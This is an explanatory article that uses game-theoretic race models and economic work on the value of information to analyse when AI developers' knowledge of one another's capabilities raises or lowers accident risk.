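# When capability transparency between AI developers raises accident risk, and when it lowers it

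## What developers reveal to one another and why it might matter for safety

Capability transparency is the extent to which rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can see how capable one another's systems are, not how they were built. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already know a good deal about each other's capabilities. They publish test scores, outside groups rank their models, and in late 2026 two of them released measurements from the training process. Researchers disagree about how this knowledge affects accident risk, the probability that an AI system causes a disaster because its developer did too little safety work. Formal study of the question goes back to a 2013 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which knowing rivals' capabilities made disaster more likely. In later models, the same knowledge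 makes disaster less likely under some conditions.

### Two developers and one safety test

Suppose two developers each have a new model that is ready for release except for a two-month safety test. A tested model is safe, while an untested one has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Whoever releases first wins the market, and only the winner's model can cause a disaster. Each developer values a safe win at 1, a safe win by the rival at 0.5, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The drop from 1 to 0.5 reflects what race models call enmity, which is how much a developer loses when a rival succeeds safely in its place, on a scale from 0 (indifference) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The numbers in this example are only illustrative.

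A developer that is far ahead wins whether or not it runs the test, so skipping the test only lowers its expected payoff from 1 to 0.8. A developer that is far behind loses either way, and its choice changes nothing. Skipping the test affects who wins only when the two developers are level. Then a developer that skips the test beats one that runs it, and two developers that make the same choice are equally likely to win. The expected payoffs to one developer when the two are level are as follows.

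| When the two are level | Rival runs the test | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Developer skips the test | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Each developer does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so two developers that know they are level both skip. Each then expects 0.60, compared with 0.75 if neither had skipped, and the chance of a disaster is 20 percent.

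Suppose that before the two developers learn they are level, each sees one chance in five of being level, two in five of being far ahead and two in five of being far behind. Skipping the test gains a developer at most 0.20 in one case out of five and loses it 0.20 in two cases out of five, so both run the test and the risk is zero. Learning that they are level raises the risk from zero to 20 percent, although neither model has changed.

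With the same payoffs but more anxious developers, learning the size of the gap can lower the risk instead. If each developer sees an 80% chance that the two are level, a 10% chance that it is ahead and a 10% chance that it is behind, both skip the test, even when one is in fact far ahead. If they then learn how far apart they are, the leader has no reason to skip, and the risk disappears. With these payoffs, a developer that puts the chance of being level below one third does best to run the test whatever its rival does, and one that puts it above two thirds does best to skip. In between, each developer does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

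### The ideas behind the example

The two months in the example illustrate a safety-performance trade-off, in which time or effort spent on safety slows a developer in the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) builds this trade-off into its model of competing states, where every unit of safety subtracts from a state's performance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes safety as "a tax on capability" because ability checks and staged release reduce risk but slow progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that highly advanced AI is faster and easier to build without regard for its safety.

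The assumed trade-off does not hold for all safety work, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of seat belts, which save lives without making a car worse at carrying people. Some AI training is similar. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that a single stage of training teaches models both to write code and to be honest and harmless. The arguments about transparency concern the remaining safety work, which takes time a rival could use.

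An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. When the developers are level, it is an equilibrium for both to skip testing, since a developer that switched to testing alone would see its payoff fall from 0.60 to 0.40. It is not an equilibrium for both to test, since either could raise its payoff from 0.75 to 0.80 by skipping. Self-interested choices can be expected to settle at an equilibrium, even if everyone involved dislikes the outcome.

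Under private information, each developer knows only its own capability, while under public information, each also knows its rivals'. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the 2013 race model compares these two conditions with a third, in which developers do not know even their own capability, and that competitors in each condition choose their best responses given what they know. A developer with private information cannot fit its choice to a rival's actual capability, so it needs a rule that does well on average over the capabilities the rival might have.

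Real developers are somewhere between the two conditions. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), a theoretical study of research races, points out that a company may fall behind without noticing because findings take time to become public. Developers therefore get news in pieces and revise their beliefs as it arrives. Researchers usually model this with Bayes' rule, which weights the prior belief in each possibility by how well that possibility explains the new evidence. The result is a posterior belief, the probability someone assigns to a claim after considering the new evidence.

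Suppose the developer that saw a one-in-five chance of being level with its rival now sees the rival post a benchmark score close to its own. If such a score turns up nine times in ten when the two are level and one time in ten when they are not, the probability that they are level rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69 percent. Skipping the test becomes the best choice at two-thirds, so even an imperfect benchmark can be enough to change the decision.

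### Position, safety effort, hazard and possibility

One announcement can carry several kinds of news. On 7 April 2026, as Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, recounts, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair the affected systems. Competitors could learn at least four things from this:

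- Anthropic's position, meaning how capable its systems were, since it also published summaries of benchmark results.
- Something of its safety effort, since it held back general access.
- A specific hazard: a model could find serious flaws in software that many people rely on.
- The fact that such a thing was possible at all.

News of position feeds directly into the reasoning of the example, because it changes the believed chance of being level.

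Revealing safety effort works differently. A developer that puts its chance of being level with its rival between one third and two thirds has good reason to run the test once it knows that the rival is running it. A developer that knows it is level has no such reason, because skipping the test when the rival runs it still yields 0.80, compared with 0.75 for testing. Outside pressure can close that gap. Bommasani and colleagues argue that when companies disclose their safety measures and third parties verify them, departures from good practice become visible and attract scrutiny, which produces a "race to the top". In the example, a penalty for skipping of slightly more than 0.05 would keep two developers testing if they already were, but it would take a penalty of more than 0.20 to get two developers that were skipping to start testing. In practice, safety effort has been hard to see. Bommasani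 and colleagues cite a 2024 index of major developers in which the average score for openness about risk mitigation was 31 percent.

A disclosed hazard also matters to people outside the race, since defenders can act on it. Ding points out that, to a rival, a confirmed danger makes rushing look riskier but also implies progress that makes catching up look more valuable.

Learning that a technology is possible can be very valuable to someone who doubts that a line of research leads anywhere. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) repeats a remark about nuclear weapons in the 1940s that no secret about the bomb was worth more than the knowledge that one could be built. In the research races of *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, companies pay to find out whether a technology is feasible, and they learn nothing from one another because they cannot observe one another's actions.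 A public success would give rivals that answer for free. It can also draw in newcomers. For example, results that demonstrate a new offensive technology could prompt investment in new weapons programmes.

None of the four requires a developer to share technical methods, such as code, training data or the trained model itself. Methods change what a rival can do, whereas news about capability changes what the rival believes and therefore what it chooses to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* makes a similar distinction within safety testing, listing the results of a dangerous-capability test separately from the dataset behind it, which others could use to train their own models, and from the techniques for drawing out hidden abilities. A company can publish detailed results about a model it keeps closed, or let anyone download a model while reporting little about what it can do. Sharing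 methods may also tighten a race by closing the real gap between developers, but that effect is separate from letting them see the gap.

### How the information travels

Leaderboards are the most public channel. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that scores models on a common scale and names their developers. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Two developers a point apart could tell that they were close but not which of them led. Leaderboards also cover mainly models that outsiders can run, so a developer's strongest unreleased system may be missing.

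Developers' own model reports go further, partly because some disclosure laws now require them. They give the results of pre-release tests and often describe safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in a technical report that some companies have also published safety frameworks. These specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, and describe how test results affect decisions about development and release. A rival that reads the test results alongside the framework can judge how far a developer has progressed and what it will probably do next.

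A warning about a dangerous ability can reveal something about the sender's progress, even if it includes no score. In Ding's model, a warning establishes only that the hazard is real, but because more advanced projects turn up dangerous findings more often, it also gives the rival evidence of how advanced the sender is.

Developers may also share evaluations with each other before release, which gives a rival earlier notice than a leaderboard would. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests a restricted version of this. Developers would promptly tell one another about serious alignment problems, in which a model does not behave as its makers intend. If a model had dangerous capabilities, they would report only that it had crossed some high threshold, and would wait until release to share more.

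The newest way developers reveal their progress to one another is by publishing their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lower is better, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves in late 2026. Such curves show how fast a developer is improving as well as where it stands. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

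### Two opposed expectations

The first argument for transparency is that a developer that cannot see its rivals' capabilities may overestimate them and cut safety to win a race that is not close. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The project went ahead, partly because of uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The example only partly supports the argument, because the project continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone. The first test explosion took place in July 1945, two months after Germany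 surrendered.

Transparency may also allow restraint that no developer would risk alone. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a step towards pacing, which means limiting capability growth to the speed of safety work. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The reasoning is somewhat persuasive, because developers would struggle to keep to a common limit on capability without a common way to measure it.

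Those who expect harm from transparency begin with the case of a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which states discover that they are close and cut corners on safety for a small edge. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* adds that a developer that learns it is falling behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. It also warns that pre-release evaluation results could alert competitors to coming products and lead them to rush their own. On this view, ignorance is protective because a developer that does not know how close the race is cannot tell whether a small sacrifice of safety would win it.

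Some of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of disclosure as one. The California report's "race to the top" depends on making safety practices visible, which is compatible with the worry that revealing capability scores provokes rivals. When both sides do mean revealing developers' positions in the race, they disagree about how often developers will turn out to be close and how much a small sacrifice of safety improves the chance of winning. The second point matters a great deal in the example, where skipping the test guarantees a win when the developers are level. If luck also played a part, two developers that expected each other to test would keep testing unless skipping raised the chance of winning from 50 percent to more than 83 percent.

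In a summary of their own work, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that top AI laboratories regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They suggest that an uncertain path of development makes the gamble unattractive even to close rivals. The observation fits that explanation, but laboratories might also invest in safety because customers, regulators or staff demand it, whatever the rankings show. The observation also doesn't show how much more the laboratories would have spent on safety if they had known less about one another.

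## How public information can leave everyone worse off

Free information never harms a person who decides alone, because that person can always ignore it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, formalized this idea by comparing experiments, meaning any procedures whose results depend on the true state of the world, such as weather forecasts. One experiment is more informative than a second if, for every decision, someone using the first can achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever adding random noise to the first experiment's result reproduces the second. Someone with a precise forecast can blur it and act as if it were vague, so the extra precision cannot hurt. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved the converse for experiments with any number of outcomes, showing that if the first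 experiment is at least as useful for every decision, then adding noise to it can reproduce the second.

The guarantee fails once other people react to the same news. In the earlier example, two developers each saw only a one-in-five chance of being level. The table gives one developer's expected payoff before either learns the gap between them.

| | Rival will not learn the gap | Rival will learn the gap |
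|---|---|---|
| Developer will not learn the gap | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Developer will learn the gap | 0.76 | 0.72 |

If only one developer learns the gap, it skips the safety test when the two are level and wins for certain, which raises its payoff from 0.75 to 0.76. The rival's payoff falls to 0.68, though testing is still its best choice. Each developer therefore gains by learning the gap, whether or not the other learns it, but when both do, each gets 0.72. Blackwell's argument fails because a developer can't get back to the original 0.75 by ignoring the information. Its rival would still act on it, leaving the developer with 0.68.

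In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) constructed games in which information helps all the players, only the player who receives it, only the player who does not, or nobody. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) identified a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information. In these games, a single outcome is best for all the players. Developers in a race have no such outcome, because each would rather win than see its rival win.

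### Foreknowledge and lost insurance

Economists studied harmful public news long before anyone modelled AI races. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers foreknowledge, meaning early news of something that time will reveal anyway. In its numerical example, everyone has 100 units of corn today. Next year everyone will have 200 units if the year is good, which has a 60 percent chance, and 80 units if it is bad. People can trade claims to corn in either kind of year, but since they are all alike, nobody has a reason to trade. Each person's expected utility is 9.54.

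Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. That person can sell claims to 80 units of bad-year corn, which are now worthless, at the old price of 0.5 units of today's corn each, and use the 40 units received to buy claims to another 133 units of good-year corn at 0.3 each. The prospect of secret news like this, about either kind of year, raises the person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if the person can also speculate before the news gets out. The gain comes entirely from corn that other people lose. When everyone learns the news at once, prices adjust immediately, everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

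Public foreknowledge has social value when people can act on it productively. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of today's corn for about 2.5 extra units in either a good year or a bad year, but not both. Public news lets people invest for the right kind of year. But private news raises one person's expected utility about 90 times as much as public news does, so people have an incentive to spend far more on foreknowledge than it is worth to society.

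Differences of opinion can also lead people to spend too much on public information. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces information worth $5 to society. If several owners are each convinced that their own horse is fastest, and each expect to make $90 by betting on it, they will gladly split the cost of the race. Developers that each expect to rank first might support a public leaderboard for similar reasons.

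Public news becomes harmful when it arrives before people have had a chance to insure one another. Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, with each equally likely to be the lucky one, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the sacks received. If they agree in advance to split the harvest, each is sure of 50 sacks and a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If a forecaster announces the outcome before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is then only ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5.

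A guaranteed 25 sacks would also give a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of the 50 insured sacks to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that a whole community of people who dislike risk would pay an outsider to withhold the news until after trading. Early news could also help the lucky farmer grow more, but that farmer's harvest would have to exceed 200 sacks to make up for the lost insurance.

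An announcement made after the farmers have signed does no harm, and Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when news arrives. An early announcement is also harmless if the farmers had no way to insure each other, because each then expects 5 with or without it.

### Wanting to match other people

Public news can also do harm without affecting insurance. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied people who want to be right but also want to match what others do. They had in mind Keynes's comparison of financial markets to a beauty contest, in which traders try to forecast one another's forecasts. Each person i chooses a number aᵢ, and the payoff is

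uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄).

Here θ is the unknown state of the world, such as the true value of an asset. Lᵢ is the average squared distance between person i's choice and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over the whole population. The coordination weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other's choices. Subtracting L̄ makes the matching contest zero-sum, so society as a whole benefits only when choices are close to θ.

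Everyone sees a public signal y, which equals θ plus noise, and each person also sees a private signal xᵢ, which equals θ plus separate noise. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise. Let the public signal have precision α and each private signal precision β. Person i then does best to choose

aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ(θ) + rEᵢ(ā),

where ā is the average choice and Eᵢ stands for what person i expects.

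To find the equilibrium, suppose everyone puts weight k on the private signal and 1 − k on the public one. Private noise cancels out across a large population, so the average choice is kθ + (1 − k)y. Person i's best estimate of θ is (αy + βxᵢ)/(α + β). Putting both into the rule for aᵢ gives the private signal a weight of β(1 − r + rk)/(α + β). In equilibrium this weight must equal k, which gives

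k = β(1 − r) / [α + β(1 − r)].

Someone who cared only about being right would give their private signal a weight of β/(α + β). People who also want to match others give it less weight, as if it were less precise than it is, and rely more on the public signal because they know everyone else has seen it.

Each choice misses θ by the public noise times 1 − k plus the private noise times k. The expected squared error is

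(1 − k)²/α + k²/β = [α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

Differentiating with respect to α shows how the error responds to a more precise public signal:

[β(2r − 1)(1 − r) − α] / [α + β(1 − r)]³.

The error grows when this expression is positive, so making public information more precise does harm only when α is below β(2r − 1)(1 − r). This can happen only if r is above one half, meaning that people care more about matching than about being right. The table shows the effect for r = 3/4 and β = 1.

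| Public precision α | Weight the public signal deserves | Weight people give it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A poor public signal increases the error because people give it three times the weight its accuracy justifies. They do so rationally, since each person correctly expects the others to rely on it. A sufficiently good public signal reduces the error despite the excess weight.

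Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on Morris and Shin's paper, showed that their formula supports openness by central banks, though many readers had taken their result as a case against it. The factor (2r − 1)(1 − r) is largest when r = 3/4, where it equals 1/8. Extra precision can therefore do harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as each private signal. Svensson considered this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any single trader does. Svensson also found that having a public signal is better than having none whenever α is above β(2r − 1). This threshold is always below β, so a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

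Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions in their reply to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information*, but noted that the threshold is close to β when r is close to 1. They also observed that public and private signals may share errors, for instance when everyone believes the same mistaken conventional wisdom. In one version of their two-person example, a public estimate that shares an error with the private signals gives an expected squared error of about 0.39, while an independent estimate with twice the noise variance gives about 0.35. Svensson replied with a different value for the shared error, at which publishing the best available estimate does help. Shared errors seem likely among AI developers too, because they often judge one another by the same benchmarks.

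### How much people coordinate and how much they should

Whether matching is wasteful depends on the setting. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, built a general model that covers wasteful and useful coordination alike. In it, each person's best choice is a weighted average of two expectations: what everyone would choose if θ were known, and what others will in fact choose on average. Call the weight on others' choices c. Angeletos and Pavan compare it with c\*, the weight that would be best for the group if people had to keep their private signals to themselves. It is given by

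c\* = 1 − (social cost of common errors) / (social cost of scattered errors).

Everyone makes common errors together, as when all trust the same faulty forecast, while scattered errors differ from person to person. In Morris and Shin's model, both reduce welfare equally, so c\* is 0 while c equals r. People coordinate more than they should, and a public signal can reduce welfare by helping them coordinate. But when each firm's investment raises the return on other firms' investments, c\* is twice c. Better public information then always raises welfare, although it can make total investment more volatile.

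Both of these cases concern how people use imperfect information. Angeletos and Pavan also consider settings in which people would choose badly even if they knew everything. In one example, a firm that invests k receives

(θ₁ + θ₂)k − k²/2 − λθ₂K,

where K is average investment and λ is between 0 and 1. The fact θ₁ affects the private and social returns to investment equally. The fact θ₂ raises the private return by more than the social return, because investing in response to it imposes a cost on everyone else.

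Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are independent and average zero. If nobody observes θ₂, nobody responds to it, and it adds nothing to the average payoff. If everyone knows it, each firm invests θ₂ more, which adds θ₂² − θ₂²/2 − λθ₂², or (½ − λ)θ₂². This is negative when λ is above one half, so knowing θ₂ makes the firms worse off on average. Knowing θ₁ adds θ₁²/2. Neither result depends on a wish to match others, since c and c\* are zero here.

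These results assume that everyone is alike before the signals arrive. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that differences between people can widen the gap between private and social incentives enough to reverse the sign of the welfare effect. Leading AI developers differ in money, computing power and appetite for risk, so the sign may be hard to predict in their case too.

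### What carries over to an AI race

Angeletos and Pavan's investment example comes closest to the race between two developers, although they did not apply it to AI. News that the developers are level resembles θ₂, because it gives each a reason to skip a test that both would be better off running. News about the danger itself is more like θ₁. If the developers learned that an untested model had more than a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, rather than 20 percent, both testing would become an equilibrium even when they were level. Both skipping would also remain an equilibrium, so the news would not guarantee that they test. The comparison supports treating disclosures about hazards separately from disclosures about who is ahead.

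However, the exact conditions do not apply to a race between AI developers. Angeletos and Pavan assume a single equilibrium and a very large number of participants, each too small to affect the average, who adjust their choices by degrees. A race may have a handful of large developers, a winner who takes most of the prize, and more than one equilibrium.

Uncertainty about who leads works somewhat like the farmers' insurance, because the chance of being far ahead keeps both developers careful until they learn that they are level. Like the farmers, both would prefer in advance that nobody tell them where they stand.

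Unlike the farmers, the developers are not trading anything. The farmers have a contract that protects them from later news, but the developers hold back only while they remain uninformed. The losses also differ in kind. An early announcement leaves the farmers' total harvest at 100 sacks and harms them only because they dislike risk. The developers in the example care only about their average payoff, which falls from 0.75 to 0.72 entirely because of a new 4 percent chance of disaster. That disaster would also harm people outside the race.

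Developers could in principle create the missing contract by agreeing to share the winner's gains. They would have to agree before they know who leads, since a developer that knew it was far ahead would have little to gain from signing. In the example, if the winner promised to hand over slightly more than 0.06 of its payoff of 1 from a safe win, skipping the test would no longer be the better choice against a rival that runs it, even when the two were level. If they split the combined 1.5 equally, each would get 0.75 from any safe win, and skipping against a rival that tests would yield only 0.60.

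Morris and Shin's model carries over less well, because developers mostly want to win, not to match one another. The exception is the middle range of beliefs, in which each developer does best to match its rival. There, a prominent but unreliable benchmark could have too much influence, because each developer knows that the other is watching it. Svensson's one-eighth limit is not reassuring here, because the race can be harmed by accurate information as well as by noise. In Morris and Shin's model, the harm comes from noise and a perfectly accurate public signal gives the best possible result, but in the race, perfectly accurate news that the developers are level can be the most dangerous news.

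Accurate news can also help if it corrects a wasteful choice, as with Hirshleifer's productive investments. The more anxious developers each see an 80 percent chance that they are level. If they learn the true gap before deciding, the expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.63 and the chance of a disaster falls from 20 to 16 percent.

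## A race model in which knowing rivals' capabilities raises risk

The two-developer example had only three possible gaps and one safety test to run or skip. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let both capability and safety vary by degrees. They calculated the accident risk under private information, under public information and when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They warn in their summary that danger grows the more teams know about one another's capabilities, and about their own. Their formulas support this when differences in capability are large compared with how much safety precautions slow a team down. When those differences are small, learning about rivals can reduce the danger.

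### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

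Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ shows how much capabilities vary relative to that loss. Two teams' capabilities differ by μ/3 on average. When μ is 4, that gap is 1.33, which a team couldn't close even by dropping every precaution, but when μ is 0.5, it is about 0.17, which a modest cut in safety can close.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify two sources of enmity. The first is existing rivalry between the competitors. For example, the United States would presumably have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. The second is the technology itself, which may shift power so much that losing the race is bad in itself. A new fighter jet would not shift power that much, so even bitter rivals are unlikely to take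 great risks to build one first.

Enmity is also lower when a disaster is much worse than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* values a win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a disaster at −C. Rescaling these values so that a disaster counts as 0 and a win as 1 gives

e = W / (1 + C).

If a safe loss is worth nothing (W = 1) and a disaster is as bad as a win is good (C = 1), enmity is 0.5. If the disaster is instead nine times as bad, enmity is 0.1. Bitter rivals can therefore have low enmity in this model if they take the possibility of extinction seriously.

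### How much safety each team chooses

Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. If it was going to win anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε times its chance of winning. But it also wins some races it would have narrowly lost. Winning at safety s is worth s, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the team gains es in each of those races. In equilibrium, the expected gain from a small cut equals the expected loss.

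When nobody knows any capability, all teams are in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Setting the gain, esε/μ, equal to the loss, ε/n, gives

s = μ / (en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The same limit applies to the formulas below.

When each team knows only its own capability x, weak teams have more reason to take risks than strong ones. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has a lot to lose from extra risk, while a weak team wins only if its rivals are weaker still, so it has little to lose. To find the equilibrium, suppose that safety s is proportional to capability, so that s = kx. A team's score, x − s, is then (1 − k)x, and scores lie closer together than capabilities do. Cutting safety by ε therefore takes a team past rivals whose capabilities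 are up to ε/(1 − k) above its own.

The team beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the cut raises this by (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²ε / [(1 − k)μⁿ⁻¹]. Multiplying that increase by ekx and setting it equal to the expected loss, ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, leaves ek(n − 1) = 1 − k. Solving for k gives

s = x / (en − e + 1).

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability until its capability reaches 2.

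When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on what would tempt the runner-up. Call the difference between their capabilities the lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest level at which overtaking does not pay:

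s = Δ / e.

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing. When the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would give it less than the 0.2 it gets by losing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the runner-up's safety level in this equilibrium as (1 − e)Δ/e when the lead is smaller than e. The two scores are then equal and the leader wins the tie, but it would lose the race if it took any further precaution. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up takes no precautions. Because it never builds the AI, its lack of precautions doesn't directly cause a disaster, but it does keep the leader from being more careful.

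*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of an AI control method that takes six months to add once the rest of the system works. If complete safety requires only those six months of work, a leader with a three-month lead has a Δ of 0.5 in the race model. The leader would do all of the safety work if enmity were 0.5 or less, but only half of it if enmity were 1.

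### From safety levels to accident risk

The accident risk is the average of 1 − s over all the winners the race might produce. With two teams and public information, a lead of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so small leads are more likely than large ones. The leader takes risks only when its lead is below e. If μ is at least e, the risk is

∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) × 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

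With private information, the more capable team still wins, and its capability x has density 2x/μ². It takes risks only when x is below 1 + e. If μ is at least 1 + e, the risk is

∫₀¹⁺ᵉ (1 − x/(1 + e)) × 2x/μ² dx = (1 + e)²/(3μ²).

If μ is smaller than 1 + e, even the strongest possible team takes some risk, and the accident risk is 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + e)]. The table gives the accident risk for two teams.

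| Enmity e | Largest capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 8 | 0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

In the top row, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2. The stronger team wins, so the winner has taken risks only if both teams are below 2, which happens 25 percent of the time. The average risk in those cases is one third, so the overall risk is 8.3 percent. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever its lead is below 1, which happens 44 percent of the time. The average risk in those cases is 52 percent, so the overall risk is about 23 percent.

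Doubling μ from 4 to 8 halves each team's chance of being weak. With two teams, the chance that both are weak falls to a quarter, and the risk under private information falls with it. The chance that the two teams are close in capability, which matters under public information, falls only by about half. With n teams and a large μ, the risk under private information shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ, because all n teams must be weak for the race to be dangerous. Under public information, the risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ, because two close teams at the top are enough to make the race dangerous.

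Adding teams can therefore raise the risk under public information while lowering it under private information. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 12.0 to 26.5 percent, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. Under private information, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. When μ is 0.5, extra teams raise the risk under private information too.

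### When public information is the safer condition

In the bottom row of the table, where enmity is 0.5, a team that sees only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety. The strongest possible team has a capability of only 0.5 and chooses a safety level of one third, even when it is far ahead, because it can't see its rival. Like the anxious developers in the earlier example, it would take more care if it knew how far ahead it was. Public information raises the winner's average safety from 0.22 to 0.33.

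Lower enmity favours public information. With two teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety under public information, up to the limit of 1, but raises a team's safety by at most a third under private information. At an enmity of 1, public information is never the safer condition: the two risks are equal until μ reaches 1, and public information is riskier beyond that. For enmity up to about 0.6, public information is safer until μ reaches

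[(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e).

At an enmity of 0.5, this switching point is 1.67, and the risk there is 27 percent under either condition. At an enmity of 0.1, it is about 4.1, and the risk there is only about 2.5 percent under either condition.

The warning in the summary of the 2013 paper is therefore too broad. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low, and they suggest encouraging teams to share more then and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher. Bostrom, one of the three, later wrote that openness about capabilities has a "mixed effect" because it helps society oversee and adapt to AI but may intensify the race in some models.

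### What secrecy could achieve

In this model, total ignorance, where teams do not know even their own capability, is never riskier than the other two conditions. But secrecy between developers would not produce it. Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approaches would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what real competitors know. Developers today may still be unsure how far they are from the most powerful systems, but they test their own models and track their own pretraining loss, so they would have private information even if they stopped seeing one another's results.

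The practical choice is therefore between private and public information. When enmity is 1 and μ is 4, keeping capabilities private would reduce the risk from 22.9 to 8.3 percent. When both are 0.5, it would raise the risk from 66.7 to 77.8 percent.

Secrecy may also do harm that the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can interfere with building trust, which makes it harder to agree on a way out of a dangerous race. Trust matters in the model because lower enmity reduces risk in every information condition. Bostrom suggests that developers could hold shares in one another, run joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. If all the teams valued those donations as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away half would cut enmity by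 half.

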